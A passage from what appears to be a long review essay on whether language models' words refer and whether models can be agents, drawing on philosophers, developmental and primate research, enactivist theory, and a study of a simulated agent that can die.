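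Their main example is Luke, a logic student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. He reads a one-sentence article claiming that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts the claim to a friend. The claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. But Luke has plainly said something false about Peano, even though he has never met him and knows nothing accurate about him. The word refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of it traces back, through other people, to Peano.

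Now suppose some ants happen to leave tracks in the sand in the shape of the same sentence. The tracks don't refer to Peano, because no such history connects them to him. Form alone therefore can't determine reference. But Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the inputs to a language model, like Luke's article and unlike the tracks, have a history of use, which can determine what they refer to whether or not the model has information about that history.

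So a lack of sensory experience is no reason by itself to deny that a model's words refer. Whether its word "Peano" refers to Peano depends on whether the model belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen find it plausible that current models do, since the models use language in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have proved it. One might require members of the community to draw the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree. Models should be able to do this, because they learn connections between words better than anything else.

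Intending to refer is the harder requirement. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a thick version, on which speakers must intend a word to pick out whatever fits their beliefs, because Luke would fail it. They take more seriously a thin version, on which speakers need only intend, perhaps without ever thinking about it, to use a word for whatever it refers to in their community. Young children seem to meet this requirement, and ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do, since that may depend on whether intending requires something like consciousness or goals of one's own.

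A model could represent a writer's intention to refer, as Andreas's account would allow, without having such an intention itself. Its response to correction would be better evidence that it has one. Someone who means to follow the community's usage will give up a mistaken use of "beech" when a botanist points it out, and keep a correct one when a confused friend objects. A model that gives way to both is following whoever spoke last. This test would separate deference to a community from agreeableness, though it wouldn't satisfy a philosopher who thinks that intending requires consciousness.

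Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows him text and sends messages from his brain. He gradually learns to use it, and eventually writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Most people would say that he has referred to Peano, so a lack of sensory contact with the world doesn't seem to rule out reference. But Izzy also writes, "Get me out of here!" He is a human being with wants, and people answer his messages. The example is less useful for deciding whether a system trained only on recorded text has the thin intention, because readers will already assume that Izzy has intentions.

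### Meaning that depends on other people

If a model's words get their reference from the community, they might have meaning even if nothing in the model does. Grindrod (2024) defends a view of this kind in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something, and it doesn't imply having an intention. He distinguishes the mental intentionality of thoughts from the linguistic intentionality of words. Unlike Coelho Mollo and Millière, he finds it implausible that models are sources of the mental kind. But he argues that a model can use words meaningfully by relying on a language that already exists.

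Grindrod applies the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of naming to language models. Evans calls people producers if they know the bearer of a name and their use of the name keeps it referring to that person. Other people pick the name up from them. When Sam joins a company, Sam's teammates are producers. An accountant in another city who sees "Sam" on a payslip isn't a producer but still refers to Sam when using the name. On this account, a model can use names as the accountant does but can't be a producer. This seems to conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's observation that models seem able to name things they have just made.

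Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, makes a different distinction, between two ways of tracking the world. A fuel gauge tracks physically, because the fuel level moves the needle whether or not anyone is looking. A map of Pittsburgh tracks symbolically, through what people do with it. When the city builds a street, the map stays the same until somebody revises it. Ordinary assertions work like the map. If someone says that the train arrives at three and no train has come by a quarter past, the sentence doesn't change, but the speaker should take it back and others should stop relying on it.

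Leighton holds that a symbol is about the world in this second way if people are entitled to treat it as such. This requires a practice in which anyone can challenge a claim, and observations or failed actions count against it. A model's answer about the train can be part of such a practice. Theories differ on whether that is enough, or whether the answer also needs a speaker's intention or a causal history behind it. Leighton doesn't try to settle this, but thinks the practice is enough to explain how models help people coordinate.

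This explains why people can use a model's sentences as claims about the world, but people do most of the work of keeping those sentences accurate. Language-model agents do some of this work themselves. An agent that reports that the tests pass, reruns them, sees a failure and corrects its report has done part of what Leighton assigns to the map's users. Leighton would still deny that the agent is responsible for the report. Models are sensitive to norms, in that they adjust when corrected, but they don't take on their claims as commitments for which others can hold them to account.

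### What models miss without the senses

Even if a model's words refer to things, the model may know less about those things than people do. Xu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from people in two earlier surveys. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others measured how much people experience the thing through senses such as sight and smell, or through actions of body parts such as the hand and foot. The models agreed with people most on the non-sensory ratings, less on the sensory ones, and least on those about action. Models also trained on images agreed more closely with people on visual features.

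One would expect this pattern if writers leave out what every reader already knows from having a body. Few people write down which muscles they use to open a jar. Images supply some of the missing information about how things look, but a photograph of a jar shows little about the effort of opening it. The comparison between models with and without images is only suggestive, because those models also differed in other ways, and all of them are several generations old as of late 2026.

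Low agreement between a model's and people's ratings of smell or movement doesn't show that the model's words fail to refer. Someone born without a sense of smell would presumably rate "coffee" differently from other people and still be talking about coffee. The ratings measure what a system has learned about a thing, and externalists hold that referring to it requires very little such knowledge.

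Research on people blind from birth shows how much someone can learn about a sense they lack. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to sort and compare animals. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about size, shape and texture, but not about colour. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance from descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to describe. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is, for example that bats probably have fur because they are mammals.

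That strategy works badly for colours, which are often arbitrary, but blind people still understand a good deal about how colour works. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues found in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021) that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations, and made similar inferences about objects the researchers had invented.

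These studies count against the idea that words for visible things are meaningless to people who can't see. They offer only limited support for text-only models, because people blind from birth have their other senses, move around, and learn language from people who respond to them. In Harnad's terms, blind people have plenty of directly learned words from which to work out the rest. Models may also have different strengths. A model trained on much of the web has processed "yellow banana" many times, so it should do well on the arbitrary facts that blind participants often didn't know. Ratings of single words can't show whether it also understands why stop signs share a colour.

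### Reference and intention

An intention about the world has to be about something in particular. A system that plans to fix a parser needs some state that concerns that particular parser, or nothing would make one outcome a success and another a failure. Reference may therefore be necessary for such an intention. But it isn't sufficient, because a map of Pittsburgh refers to Pittsburgh and has no intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise think it unlikely that grounded states are enough for agency.

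The need for an intention to refer complicates this. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, which they separate from whether the model itself refers to something by using them. If even the words need the thin intention, then reference already depends on a little agency, and nobody can establish reference first and add intentions later. If Grindrod is right that words can rely on the existing language, a model's sentence about the parser could be meaningful with no intention behind it, but it would not yet be anyone's plan to fix the parser.

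Software is an unusually easy case for reference. A parser is itself text, so it can appear in a model's input, while a horse can't. A language-model agent can read the parser's file, change it, and see the test results. Its use of "the parser" therefore doesn't have to rely on other people's testimony, whether or not its use of "horse" does. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content would belong to the underlying model, a planning module, or the whole loop as it runs over time. The same question arises for intentions, because a state that is about the parser at one step of the loop isn't a plan unless something carries it through later steps.

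## Why some theorists put agency before language

Animals have control systems that carry a plan from one step to the next. Tomasello thinks that animals had such systems long before any of them could speak, and that early humans developed language to coordinate agents who were already pursuing goals. Even if he is right, it may not follow that no system could acquire agency from language.

### Agents as control systems

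Tomasello takes his model of action from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating machines that began in the 1940s. *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) gives such a machine three components: a goal, a means of changing its surroundings, and a way to perceive whether the surroundings match the goal. A thermostat has all three. Someone sets it to 25 degrees, and it compares that setting with the room's temperature and runs the heater or cooler until the two match. The components form a circle, because each action changes what the machine perceives, and what it perceives determines the next action.

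Their example of the human version is a person who faces a closed box and wants it open. She considers what she knows and the relevant features of the situation, such as the lock but not the colour of the box. Then she chooses a plan, and the goal and the plan together make up her intention. After acting she checks the result, and if the box is still shut she usually tries again, perhaps in a different way. Plans also contain smaller plans. To open the box with a key, she has to walk to a drawer and find the key while still aiming to open the box.

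Tomasello and colleagues also offer a test of what someone's goal is. Suppose a child is about to cut the box open with her new scissors when somebody else opens it. She will be pleased if she only wanted it open, but upset if she wanted to open it herself. A goal can therefore include the agent's own action, and it can also include doing something together with another person.

On a podcast with the physicist Sean Carroll, Tomasello explained why animals would need such a system. Squirrels everywhere store nuts for the winter, so this behaviour must have evolved. But a squirrel couldn't inherit instructions for where to hide a particular nut, so it has to look around and decide. In his view, squirrels evolved the machinery for making that decision. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), in a passage that Spinuzzi (2023) quotes, he defines agency by how organisms do things rather than what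 they do. Blinking when something flies toward the eye is useful, but it isn't agency, because the animal doesn't direct it toward a goal.

### Four forms of agency

Tomasello describes four forms of agency, which he thinks evolved one after another in the lineage that led to humans. They differ in how much of its own behaviour an animal can regulate.

Tomasello attributes goal-directed agency to early vertebrates and uses lizards as a living example. *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, emptywheel's blog summary of his book, contrasts the lizard with a nematode, a tiny worm that moves about and either gets food in its mouth or doesn't. A lizard has to leave its hiding place, go where there are insects, and pick one out. Tomasello told Carroll that organisms without a nervous system probably have no goals, though he called this speculation. He would therefore probably not count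 bacteria as agents, although *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* does.

Early mammals added intentional agency. They had what Tomasello calls an executive tier, a second level of control that supervises the first. A mammal can consider several possible actions before acting, and learn from the results. A lizard that misses an insect can try again, but a squirrel can also compare two routes to a branch before it jumps.

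Tomasello attributes rational agency to early apes. It adds a reflective tier that monitors decision-making. In *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022), he says that many mammals can feel uncertain and take this into account, but great apes can sometimes work out that they are uncertain because they lack a particular piece of information, and then go and get it. They can also revise a belief when new information arrives. He notes that Peter Carruthers and David Williams instead interpret such results as apes responding to feelings of uncertainty or effort without monitoring their own thoughts.

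Humans added shared agency, for which *Shared Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) gives two conditions. Each partner must have the goal of acting together, and both must know, as part of their common ground, that they share this goal. Each partner then has a role and must fit it to the other's. Because either may be tempted to leave, they often begin with a joint commitment, as when one asks "Want to do this?" and the other answers "Sure". Larger groups later formed collective agencies, with norms that members enforce on one another.

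Tomasello thinks this change happened because humans became interdependent. Once people could get good food only by foraging together, anyone who kept all the food would soon have had no partners. He dates collaborative foraging to less than a million years ago, perhaps half a million, and conventional languages to roughly the last 100,000 to 200,000 years. If these dates are right, people foraged together for hundreds of thousands of years with at most a rudimentary language.

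### Language as a tool for coordination

People could have coordinated without words by pointing. Suppose two people in a forest both know that they need wood for a spear, and one points at a branch. The other understands that this branch would make a good spear. If they had been looking for food, the same gesture might have meant that there were berries there. Pointing only directs attention, and the partner works out the rest from what they both know they are doing. Tomasello thinks that pantomime, such as miming a throw to propose a hunt, was another early form of communication.

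Words are conventions that let members of a group coordinate even if they don't know each other. According to *Meaning as mentalization* (Forgács, 2024), Tomasello calls language "the icing on the cake" and doesn't think words differ in kind from earlier forms of cooperative communication. Children learn their first words in routines they already share with adults, where they can tell what the adult is trying to do.

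He also argues that people needed an earlier form of communication to settle on their first words. Nobody could have started the first language by announcing, "Let's call that a tree," because the listeners would already have needed a language to understand the announcement.

Language still matters in Tomasello's theory. *The SocialAI school*, which applies the theory to artificial agents, notes that he thinks language changes how people categorise the world and lets them learn from instruction. Tomasello compares a person thinking alone to a jazz musician improvising alone in an apartment, on an instrument other people built and in a style other people invented.

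### What children do before and after they talk

Infants show the first signs of shared agency before they can say much. At about 9 to 12 months, they begin to point and to attend to an object together with an adult, looking from the object to the adult's face and back. In a 2006 study by Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues, 12-month-olds pointed out an object to an adult who was looking for it, although they had nothing obvious to gain.

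Chimpanzees have surprising difficulty with pointing. Tomasello describes an experiment in which a person hides food and then points to it. Infants find the food easily, but chimpanzees fail. The chimpanzees can find it when the person gives away its location by lifting the container a little, which rules out the explanation that they can't cope with a human experimenter or don't want the food.

Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello (2006) tested how young children and chimpanzees respond when a partner stops taking part in a shared activity. They gave 18- and 24-month-old children and three young chimpanzees four activities to do with an adult, two with a problem to solve and two that were only games. In one problem, the partners had to pull opposite ends of a tube to open it. In one game, one partner dropped a block down a tube and the other caught it in a cup. The adult stopped at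 a set point in each activity. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to continue, and none of the chimpanzees did.

Three chimpanzees are too few to represent a species, and they were playing with a human. It is also unclear whether a child who gestures at an idle adult feels that they are doing something together or just wants the block to come down the tube again. *Explaining interindividual differences in toddlers' collaboration with unfamiliar peers* reports that 18-month-olds coordinate well with adults but don't solve problems together with other children until they are two or three. This may be because adults do much of the coordinating for them.

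Children start to treat a joint task as binding at about three. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), a review of research on moral reasoning, describes a 2009 study by Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues in which an adult unexpectedly stopped playing with a child. Three-year-olds tried harder to bring the adult back if the adult had invited them to play together, but the invitation made no difference to two-year-olds. In another experiment, someone tempted three- and four-year-olds away from an activity with an adult. Children who had a joint commitment with the adult were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing over a tool.

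Gräfenhain and colleagues reported a related result in *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* (2013). Three-year-olds either agreed to play with a puppet or played individually, and then walked to fetch containers. On the way, the puppet had trouble continuing. Of the children who had agreed to play together, 67% waited or helped, compared with 20% of the others. The analysis covered only 33 children, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Still, the walk was incidental to the game, which suggests that the children felt bound to their partner as well as interested in the game.

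Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012) studied whether children keep helping a partner after receiving their own reward. Pairs of children worked an apparatus together, and one child received a reward early. The other would get one only if the first kept working. Children of three and a half usually continued until their partner received a reward, but did so less readily when they had not earned their own by collaborating. Children of two and a half did not reliably continue, though a second experiment indicated that they understood how the apparatus worked.

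Even at three, children do not fully understand commitment. In *Should I stay or should I go?* (Bonalumi, Siposova and colleagues, 2023), a partner left a joint activity either for a selfish reason or to meet a moral obligation. The 60 three-year-olds tested reacted in much the same way to both, whereas adults would presumably excuse the second. *The Sense of Commitment* (2016) also questions whether the strict philosophical notion of commitment applies to very young children, since it requires both partners to know together that one has offered something and the other has accepted it.

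These experiments support only part of the claim that agency comes before language. Infants pursue goals, share attention and point before they can speak. But the evidence that children feel bound by a joint task comes from three-year-olds, who speak fairly well, and in Gräfenhain's experiments someone made the commitment in words. So children may need language, or at least benefit from it, to understand commitments, but the results don't establish this, because many other abilities also develop between two and three.

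### Disputes about apes and infants

The primatologist Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees for decades in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, disagreed that only humans form joint goals. He reported that chimpanzees there take different roles when they hunt monkeys. Some drive the monkeys through the trees, others block their escape, and another may move ahead to ambush them. Hunters also receive more meat than chimpanzees that only watch.

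Tomasello doubts that chimpanzees hunting monkeys together have a joint goal. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (2022), he describes an experiment by Shona Duguid and colleagues in which two chimpanzees were each eating raisins when some bananas appeared a few metres away. They could get the bananas only if both went, and going meant losing the raisins because a door locked behind them. In almost every trial, one simply set off and the other followed. The chimpanzees succeeded less often when a barrier made it hard for them to see each other. They could have called or gestured over the barrier before giving up their raisins, but they never did, whereas children in the same situation often communicated. Tomasello thinks monkey hunts begin in the same way, with one chimpanzee taking the risk and others following.

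Leading and following could also produce what looks like a division of roles, if each hunter takes whatever position the others have left open. Field observations can't easily distinguish this from a joint plan. But an experiment with bananas in captivity doesn't tell us much about hunters who have spent years learning to work together. The disagreement is also partly about facts. According to the summary of *The Evolution of Agency* in emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency*, chimpanzees don't distinguish between hunters and free riders when they divide the meat, which conflicts with Boesch's reports from Taï.

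Raphaela Heesen and colleagues found more direct evidence of something like commitment in *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* (2021). They observed chimpanzees and bonobos whose grooming or play had been naturally interrupted. The apes tended to resume with the same partner, usually in the same place, and often groomed the same part of the body or played the same kind of game. Researchers had treated resumption in humans as a sign of joint commitment, so to be consistent they should give it some weight in apes. Anyone who thinks the apes just wanted more grooming has to allow that Warneken's toddlers may just have wanted more of the game. In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (2025), Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues extend the question to the kind of game the three chimpanzees had failed at, though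 their title describes the evidence only as potential.

Tomasello acknowledges that some researchers attribute joint action, commitments and even norms to great apes (he cites a 2022 article by Heesen and Marlen Fröhlich). He replies that if apes had all this, it would be unclear why they have not created cultures like ours. This is a reasonable question but not a strong objection. As Tomasello emphasises, human children also depend on adults for far longer than young apes do, and that could explain much of the difference in the culture each species accumulates.

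Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, accept Tomasello's main idea but dispute much of his timetable. He holds that children begin to treat others as partners who can make claims on them at about three. Moll and colleagues think a simpler form of this relation exists far earlier, because infants smile and coo at people by two or three months and get upset when an adult's face goes still. They also doubt that three-year-olds think of themselves as members of a group competing with others. In one experiment, children under four or five did not realise that they could win a bead-threading race by taking beads their opponent needed.

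The critics also object to the comparison with apes. Psychologists have often compared human infants with juvenile or adult apes, which confuses differences between species with differences in age. Some critics also complain that theorists keep raising the standard for what counts as uniquely human as apes prove more capable than the theorists had assumed. In *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking* (2016), Moll argues that living chimpanzees are a poor guide to our common ancestor, because chimpanzees have also evolved for at least six million years since it lived.

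These disputes cast more doubt on Tomasello's sequence than on his claim that agency came before language. If Boesch and Heesen are right, apes have more kinds of agency without language than he allows, and joint action may be older than humanity.

### Theorists who put language first

The philosopher Donald Davidson denied that a creature without language could have thoughts. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he argued that having a thought requires being able to interpret someone else's speech, and he developed the argument in "Rational Animals" (1982). A creature with beliefs, he said, must understand that its beliefs can be false, and it can understand this only by communicating with another creature about things they both respond to.

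Davidson illustrated the first step with someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty. His surprise involves recognising that his belief was wrong. Davidson also discussed a dog that barks up one tree after the cat it was chasing has gone up another. We say the dog believes the cat is in the tree it is barking up, but it is hard to say whether the dog thinks of that tree as an oak or as the oldest tree in sight. Davidson thought that without language, nothing about the dog would give its belief such definite content.

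If acting intentionally requires beliefs of this kind, then squirrels aren't agents in the demanding sense. Tomasello can reply that a squirrel needs only to detect a mismatch between its goal and its situation, as even a thermostat does. *A History of Emerging Modes?*, a commentary on his work, similarly criticises philosophers for neglecting forms of thought that aren't attitudes to propositions. So the disagreement is partly about what to call a thought. But the research on apes is relevant to Davidson's first step, because if apes really revise their beliefs when they see that they were wrong, then recognising error doesn't depend on language. If Carruthers and Williams are right that apes respond only to feelings, the research is less of a problem for Davidson.

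Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) puts language before agency in the case of commitments. He treats a commitment as a status, like owing money, that people have within a practice of holding one another to account. Someone who says that the tests pass becomes responsible for giving reasons if challenged, and entitles others to repeat the claim. Participants keep score of what each is committed and entitled to. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things makes no claim, because it doesn't treat "red" as implying "coloured" or ruling out "green". Brandom similarly treats intentions as acknowledgements of commitments to act.

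Children have been found to treat a joint task as binding only after they can talk. This doesn't imply that language comes before every kind of agency, since people have to be able to do things before they can hold each other responsible. A reader could learn a great deal from written records about what Brandom calls scorekeeping, the practice of tracking each other's commitments, because people constantly write things like "you said you would do the tests". But whether a speaker is committed also depends on how the speaker and others treat the promise afterwards.

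The psychologist Cecilia Heyes disagrees with Tomasello about where these human abilities came from. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that children acquire imitation, mindreading and language itself by cultural learning, much as they learn to read. On her view, people inherit a more sociable temperament, attention that turns readily toward others, and greater general powers of learning and memory, but no specialised mechanism for reading minds. One supporting study looked at deaf people in Nicaragua who had developed a new sign language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that older signers, who had few signs for mental states, were worse than younger ones at predicting the actions of someone with a false belief. The older signers improved over the next two years as they learned more of these signs.

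Of the three accounts, Heyes's is the most favorable to the view that a system could learn about agents from language, because it treats an ability that seems basic to joint action as something a general learner can pick up from its culture. But the children in her account already have goals, and they learn the ability in conversation with adults. Davidson's account is no more helpful to the case for text alone, because his speakers respond to a common object and to each other, which a reader of recorded text does not do.

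### From one history to a necessity

Tomasello traces how agency came before language in one line of descent. This doesn't establish that a system can acquire agency only through a process that doesn't involve language. A sceptic would have to assume that as well to conclude that a language model can't become an agent by learning from text.

His argument about the first words doesn't establish it either. It shows that someone must have been communicating before there was a language, but a model doesn't have to invent a language. The first compiler for a programming language has to be written in some other language, but programmers can then write the next one in the new language itself. In the same way, the first speakers may have needed to be agents already, while a later learner starts from what they produced.

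Even in Tomasello's own work, the order isn't the same everywhere. He told Carroll that he has nothing to say about octopuses and insects, which are not on the evolutionary line to humans and may have become agents in their own ways. The order is also different in childhood. *Agency and Cognitive Development* (Tomasello 2024) describes infants as goal-directed agents from birth who become capable of joint agency at 9 to 12 months but don't begin to monitor their own thinking until they are three or four. In evolution, on his account, apes had that reflective control before humans had shared agency. If children can acquire these two abilities in the opposite order, the evolutionary order can't be the only possible one.

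Tomasello defines agency by how behaviour is organised. He compares this to biologists' discovery that living things consist of ordinary matter in a special arrangement and contain no vital substance. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. On either definition, a system that qualifies is an agent regardless of how it became one. In his article on artificial agents, Tomasello writes that efforts to make AI more human-like could benefit from studying how biological agents evolved, which is advice to engineers rather than an argument that they must fail.

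A language-model agent that keeps working until a failing test passes would have much of the organisation that Tomasello describes, but its developers started with language, reversing the natural order. It is a counterexample to the claim that agency must come before competence with language. However, it has also been through post-training and has tools to act with, so it isn't evidence that recorded text is enough to produce agency.

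If a model learned to predict text before it could act, a sceptic could still defend the claim that agency precedes language by saying that what the model first learned was not really language. Birhane and McGann would say this, since they think of language as a practice among living people. But the claim is then true of models by definition, so we can no longer use it to judge whether a model that has learned to predict text could go on to act.

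Some theorists defend a premise close to the missing one. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) write that infants' social learning is "only possible" because of their goal-driven actions, and they are sceptical of computational models that leave out the learner's own activity. Their claim about infants would apply to models only if no other kind of learner could reach the same result. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) goes further and says that agency is something a creature enacts by taking part in coordinated activity. It cites Tomasello in support, but his evidence shows how human cooperation develops, and the paper itself adds the claim about what agency consists in.

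Davidson also held that having thoughts requires the right history as well as the right physical organisation. In 1987 he imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact physical copy of him, which would walk and talk as he did. He denied that the copy would have thoughts or mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them by dealing with the things they were about. Many philosophers find this conclusion hard to accept. A language model also does have a history, since it was trained on the writing of people who had dealt with the things their words were about.

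Enactivists give a more direct reason to think the history is necessary. They hold that an animal's control system serves a body that will die if the control system fails, and that a system without such a body can't have goals of its own. On this view, keeping a room warm isn't a thermostat's own goal, because the thermostat's survival doesn't depend on the temperature.

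## Whether agency needs a body with something at stake

Unlike a thermostat, a bacterium dies if it doesn't find food, and enactivists think this is why finding food can be the bacterium's own goal.

Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros explain in *Transforming Agency* how an organism can have something at stake. A bacterium constantly makes the chemicals it consists of, including those in the membrane that separates it from the water. It needs sugar to keep doing this, while some other chemicals would damage its membrane or metabolism. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium and these chemicals are bad for it, although nobody has set it a goal. When it swims to where sugar is more concentrated, it helps keep itself alive. Enactivists call such a system precarious because it will cease to exist unless it acts to maintain itself.

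### Three conditions on agency

In 2009 Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde compared definitions of agency from fields such as robotics, philosophy and psychology. They found a common core, "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms", and derived three conditions for agency from it.

Individuality comes from the words "a system". An agent has to set its own boundary by producing, or at least sustaining, itself as something separate from its surroundings, whereas an observer can draw a line around anything, such as a thermostat and half the wall behind it. Normativity comes from "goals or norms". A system that sustains itself can also fail to do so, which makes some things good or bad for it. Interactional asymmetry comes from "by itself". The agent has to be the source of what it does and regulate its dealings with its surroundings by its own norms.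 Reaching for a bike therefore counts as acting, while being pushed toward it by the wind doesn't.

An agent's norms can come from habits as well as metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a person's habits also form a self-sustaining network, which gives the person an identity to preserve. Someone who identifies as a philosopher, for example, will struggle to get a sentence right even though a clumsy one doesn't threaten their survival.

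### The verdict on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. Their revised text covers reasoning models and ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product, so the conclusion applies to more than early chatbots.

On individuality, they point out that people build a model and keep it running. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, because the model is a set of operations that transform input text, and the hardware works the same way whether or not it is processing anything.

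On normativity, they say that a model is not precarious and that its goals come from outside, through a loss function that developers chose. They also say that ChatGPT doesn't recognise its own failures, although it can often find a mistake when asked to look. This part of the argument is weak, because they also report that developers now build self-checking into reasoning models. An agent that reads an error message and changes its code has recognised a failure too. They could reply that the error message is just another prompt, but by that standard the sugar that the bacterium responds to is also a prompt.

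More fundamentally, they argue that failure doesn't matter to the model. They call its output purpose-structured, because the model learned from text that people wrote for a purpose, and purpose-bounded, because later training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. They deny that the output is purposeful, since the model doesn't care whether it reaches the goal.

Of the conditions for agency, models come closest to meeting interactional asymmetry. A bare model runs only when prompted and retains nothing of what it processed. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to keep pursuing his aim. Developers give models similar help by adding memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other agents to work with. A model that writes a plan and then reads it back is partly steering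 itself. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions bring a model closer to being the source of its behaviour, but they still deny that it is an agent, because it has neither individuality nor norms of its own. Their case against calling such a model an agent therefore rests almost entirely on those first two conditions.

In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) reach the same conclusion about newer tools, such as agents that manage a calendar or find the best monitor to buy. They say the system follows the user's intention in these cases.

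Agency can also be spread across a person and a machine. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a writer whose software keeps suggesting the next words, based on what the writer has written before. The writer may accept a suggested phrase as exactly what they meant. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, because the intention takes shape partly between the person and the machine. Unlike a notebook, which also extends a person's thinking, the software suggests what to think next. The writer is still the only autonomous agent in the pair, so the machine can help form an intention without having intentions of its own.

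### What speakers have at stake

Birhane and McGann argue that linguistic agency requires embodiment, participation and precariousness. Bodies give people reasons to speak, and shared experience to fall back on when words fail. Participation means that speakers work out meanings together, so an utterance is incomplete until somebody takes it up. They therefore think minimal language is closer to playing with an infant who can't yet talk than to producing grammatical sentences without a body.

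Precariousness here includes social risks as well as threats to survival. A conversation can break down, and people can lose their standing with others because of what they say. A colleague who promises to do the tests and doesn't may lose the programmer's trust. Birhane and McGann hold that ChatGPT risks nothing when it produces text, even when the text contains a promise.

Birhane and McGann illustrate all three requirements with "algospeak", the vocabulary people invent to get past automatic filters on social media. Users write "unalive" for "dead", "accountants" for "sex workers" and "leg booty" for "LGBT+" because the filtered subjects matter to them. The new words depend on other users, who adopt them and work out their meaning from a life they share outside the text. Birhane and McGann accept that a model might swap words if prompted, but think it unlikely to do so unprompted to keep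 a conversation going. They wrote in 2024 that if models felt pressure to keep conversations going, we would probably already see them steering conversations toward what they "want" to talk about.

An agent told to deliver a message might invent a code word after a filter blocked the plain one, but that wouldn't be good evidence that the agent had something at stake. Birhane and McGann could fairly say that the urgency belonged to whoever gave the instructions. It would be better evidence if a model kept returning to a subject that neither its users nor its developers had given it any reason to pursue.

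Birhane and McGann argue that inflated claims about models assume that models capture a complete language and learn from complete data. Stephen Downes, who thinks their paper is wrong in interesting ways, objects that he knows nobody who believes either. If Downes is right, few people hold the view they attack, but the three requirements survive because they concern what a speaker needs, not how much data there is.

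### A simulated agent that can die

Researchers have found many enactive concepts difficult to measure or to implement in a computer, according to *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026). Sixin Chen and Taizhou Chen tried to do both in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, published in August 2026. They turned Birhane and McGann's requirements into a definition that someone can check against a system's design:

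synthetic linguistic agency = embodiment AND linguistic participation AND precariousness

Embodiment, participation and precariousness all have to hold for the same continuing individual. For embodiment, the system must have a state that limits what it can perceive and do, and its actions must change that state. A simulated body is enough. Participation requires two parties who respond to each other's signs and change their later behaviour as a result. Precariousness requires that the system's ability to continue can fail, depends partly on what the system does, and affects what it does later.

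These criteria are generous enough that Chen and Chen count a news recommender as a linguistic participant, with its choice of articles as the utterance and readers' clicks as the reply. The recommender fails to meet the full definition only because it has no body and nothing at stake. According to Chen and Chen, six existing systems do meet it. In one, four language-model agents negotiate over power that drains each turn, and an agent that runs out shuts down permanently. A chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations meets none of the conditions.

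They then built an agent of their own. It starts with 350 points of health, never recovers any, and dies at zero. Each event damages it according to this formula:

damage = b × (1 + (1 − health/350)) × (1 + noise)

Here b is the base damage of the event, and the noise is at most 0.3 either way. The middle term makes the agent more fragile as its health declines, so the same event does almost twice as much damage near death as at full health.

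In each encounter, a simulated partner asks the agent a question, phrased politely or as a transaction. The agent can refuse silently, refuse but appeal for protection, answer with an appeal to its vulnerability, or answer and propose an exchange. Silence causes 0 points of base damage, an appeal without an answer 0.25, and either kind of answer 1.75. Ageing then adds 4 points unless the partner protects the agent. At full health, answering therefore beats silence only if it has more than a 44% chance (1.75/4) of winning protection.

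The agent has to learn how likely each response is to win protection, given the phrasing of the request and its history with that partner and others. It then favours the response after which it expects to survive longest. In one simulated world, partners tended to reward appeals after polite requests and offers of exchange after transactional requests, while in another they did the reverse. After up to 60 encounters, the agents in each world had learned the preference that worked there and applied it to new questions from unfamiliar partners. Agents from a neutral world had no consistent preference.

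Chen and Chen tested what each part contributed by removing it. They ran the tests on two separate populations of 200 agents:

| Change | Measure | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the agent's health from its decisions | Drop in how much its choices depend on health (scale 0 to 1) | 0.052 | 0.051 |
| Scramble which phrasing went with which outcome in its memory | Drop in its preference for the right kind of answer | 0.229 | 0.236 |
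| Remove what it learned about one unusual partner | Encounters of life lost | 3.1 | 3.4 |
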